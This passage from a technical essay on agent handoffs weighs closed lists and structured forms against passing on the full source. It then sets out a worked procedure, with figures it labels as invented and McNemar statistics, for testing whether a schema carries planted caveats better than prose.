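Many handoffs need only a plain closed list. Such a list is enough if the options cover every case, including "none of these" and "can't tell", and if the receiver should treat all cases with the same label alike. For example, a list of queues with an "unclear" option is enough for routing tickets, because the next person can redirect a misrouted ticket after a delay of a few minutes.

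Usman suggests checking for such forms automatically by flagging every required closed list that has no escape value. This check would flag the priority field in Docker's ticket classifier, but it would pass the category field if it counted "other" as an escape value.

The sender should pass on the source if it is short, if its exact wording matters, or if nobody knows what the receiver will need to find out. An 80-word customer complaint is shorter than any form that could describe it faithfully. Re-grounding repaired most of the damage in Bu and colleagues' maths chains, where a single missing condition could make a problem unsolvable.

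Long sources are harder to pass on in full. The complete logs in KC and Budathoki's study gave the best results, but the longest opening prompt ran to 471,000 characters. A form with a link to the log is a reasonable compromise. MCP lets a tool return the address of a file for the client to fetch, and an A2A message part can be a web address. The receiver can then act on the form and open the log if something looks wrong, provided the log still exists and the receiver has permission to read it.

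### A test with planted caveats

Much of the evidence comes from other tasks and older models, so a builder should test a new schema on the actual task. The following procedure compares the schema with prose.

1. Check that each part of a message reaches the model. Beno put a different random code in the text and in the structured data and asked the model to repeat every code it could see. A model can't guess such a code, so any code it repeats must have arrived.
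2. Write source records that resemble the real work. Plant one qualification in most of them, such as a caveat, a blocker or a dissenting view, that ought to change what the receiver does. Leave the others clean, so that the right action is to go ahead.
3. Give the receiver each full record. If it chooses the wrong action even then, replace the record, because it can't show what a handoff loses.
4. Have the sender turn each record into two messages, one in prose and one in the schema. Both prompts must request the same content, or the test will measure the difference between the instructions.
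5. Give each message to a fresh copy of the receiver. Note whether the planted qualification was in the message and which action the receiver chose.

Suppose a builder does this with 200 records, 150 of them with a planted qualification and 50 clean. All the figures that follow are invented. These are the results for the 150:

| | Prose | Schema |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualification arrived | 108 | 126 |
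| Arrived, but the receiver took the wrong action | 9 | 9 |
| Went missing, and the receiver took the wrong action | 36 | 21 |
| Right action | 105 | 120 |

The receiver ignored nine qualifications in each format, so the schema's advantage comes from the sender leaving out fewer. If the figures in the second row had been much higher, the builder should have changed the receiver's instructions rather than the message.

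Because each record went through both formats, the builder can compare them pair by pair:

| | Schema right | Schema wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prose right | 96 | 9 |
| Prose wrong | 24 | 21 |

The schema did better on 24 of the 150 records and prose did better on 9. On the other 117 they did equally well or badly, so those records don't help determine which format is better. If the format made no difference, each of the 33 records with different results would be equally likely to favor either format, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time (exact McNemar's test). The schema's advantage is 15 records out of 150, or 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 17 points.

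KC and Budathoki used McNemar's test in the same way. With the structured note, Devstral solved 23 jobs that it had failed from the code alone, and failed 4 that it had solved from the code alone. But the test assumes that the pairs are independent, and their 181 interrupted jobs came from only 75 original jobs. A builder who makes 200 records by changing the names in 20 templates violates this assumption more severely and will get an overconfident result.

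A schema can also handle one kind of qualification badly without the total showing it. The builder should therefore count each kind separately, but if the 150 records include 40 blockers and 40 dissents, 40 of each is enough to detect only large differences.

The longer form can make the receiver stop needlessly on clean records. Suppose the receiver stopped on 2 of the 50 clean records when it read prose and on 11 when it read the schema, because the sender had filled the extra fields with minor worries. Over all 200 records, the receiver then took the right action 153 times with prose and 159 times with the schema, which is almost a tie.

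Neither total predicts how well the schema will work in practice, because three quarters of the test records had a planted qualification. The share may be far lower in real work. If 100 out of 1,000 messages have an important qualification, the schema prevents 10 wrong actions on those messages. On the other 900, it raises the rate of needless stops from 4% to 22%, which adds 162 stops. The schema is then worth using only if a wrong action is more than about 16 times as bad as a needless stop. Merging code that breaks the backups probably is, but sending a ticket to the wrong queue probably isn't.
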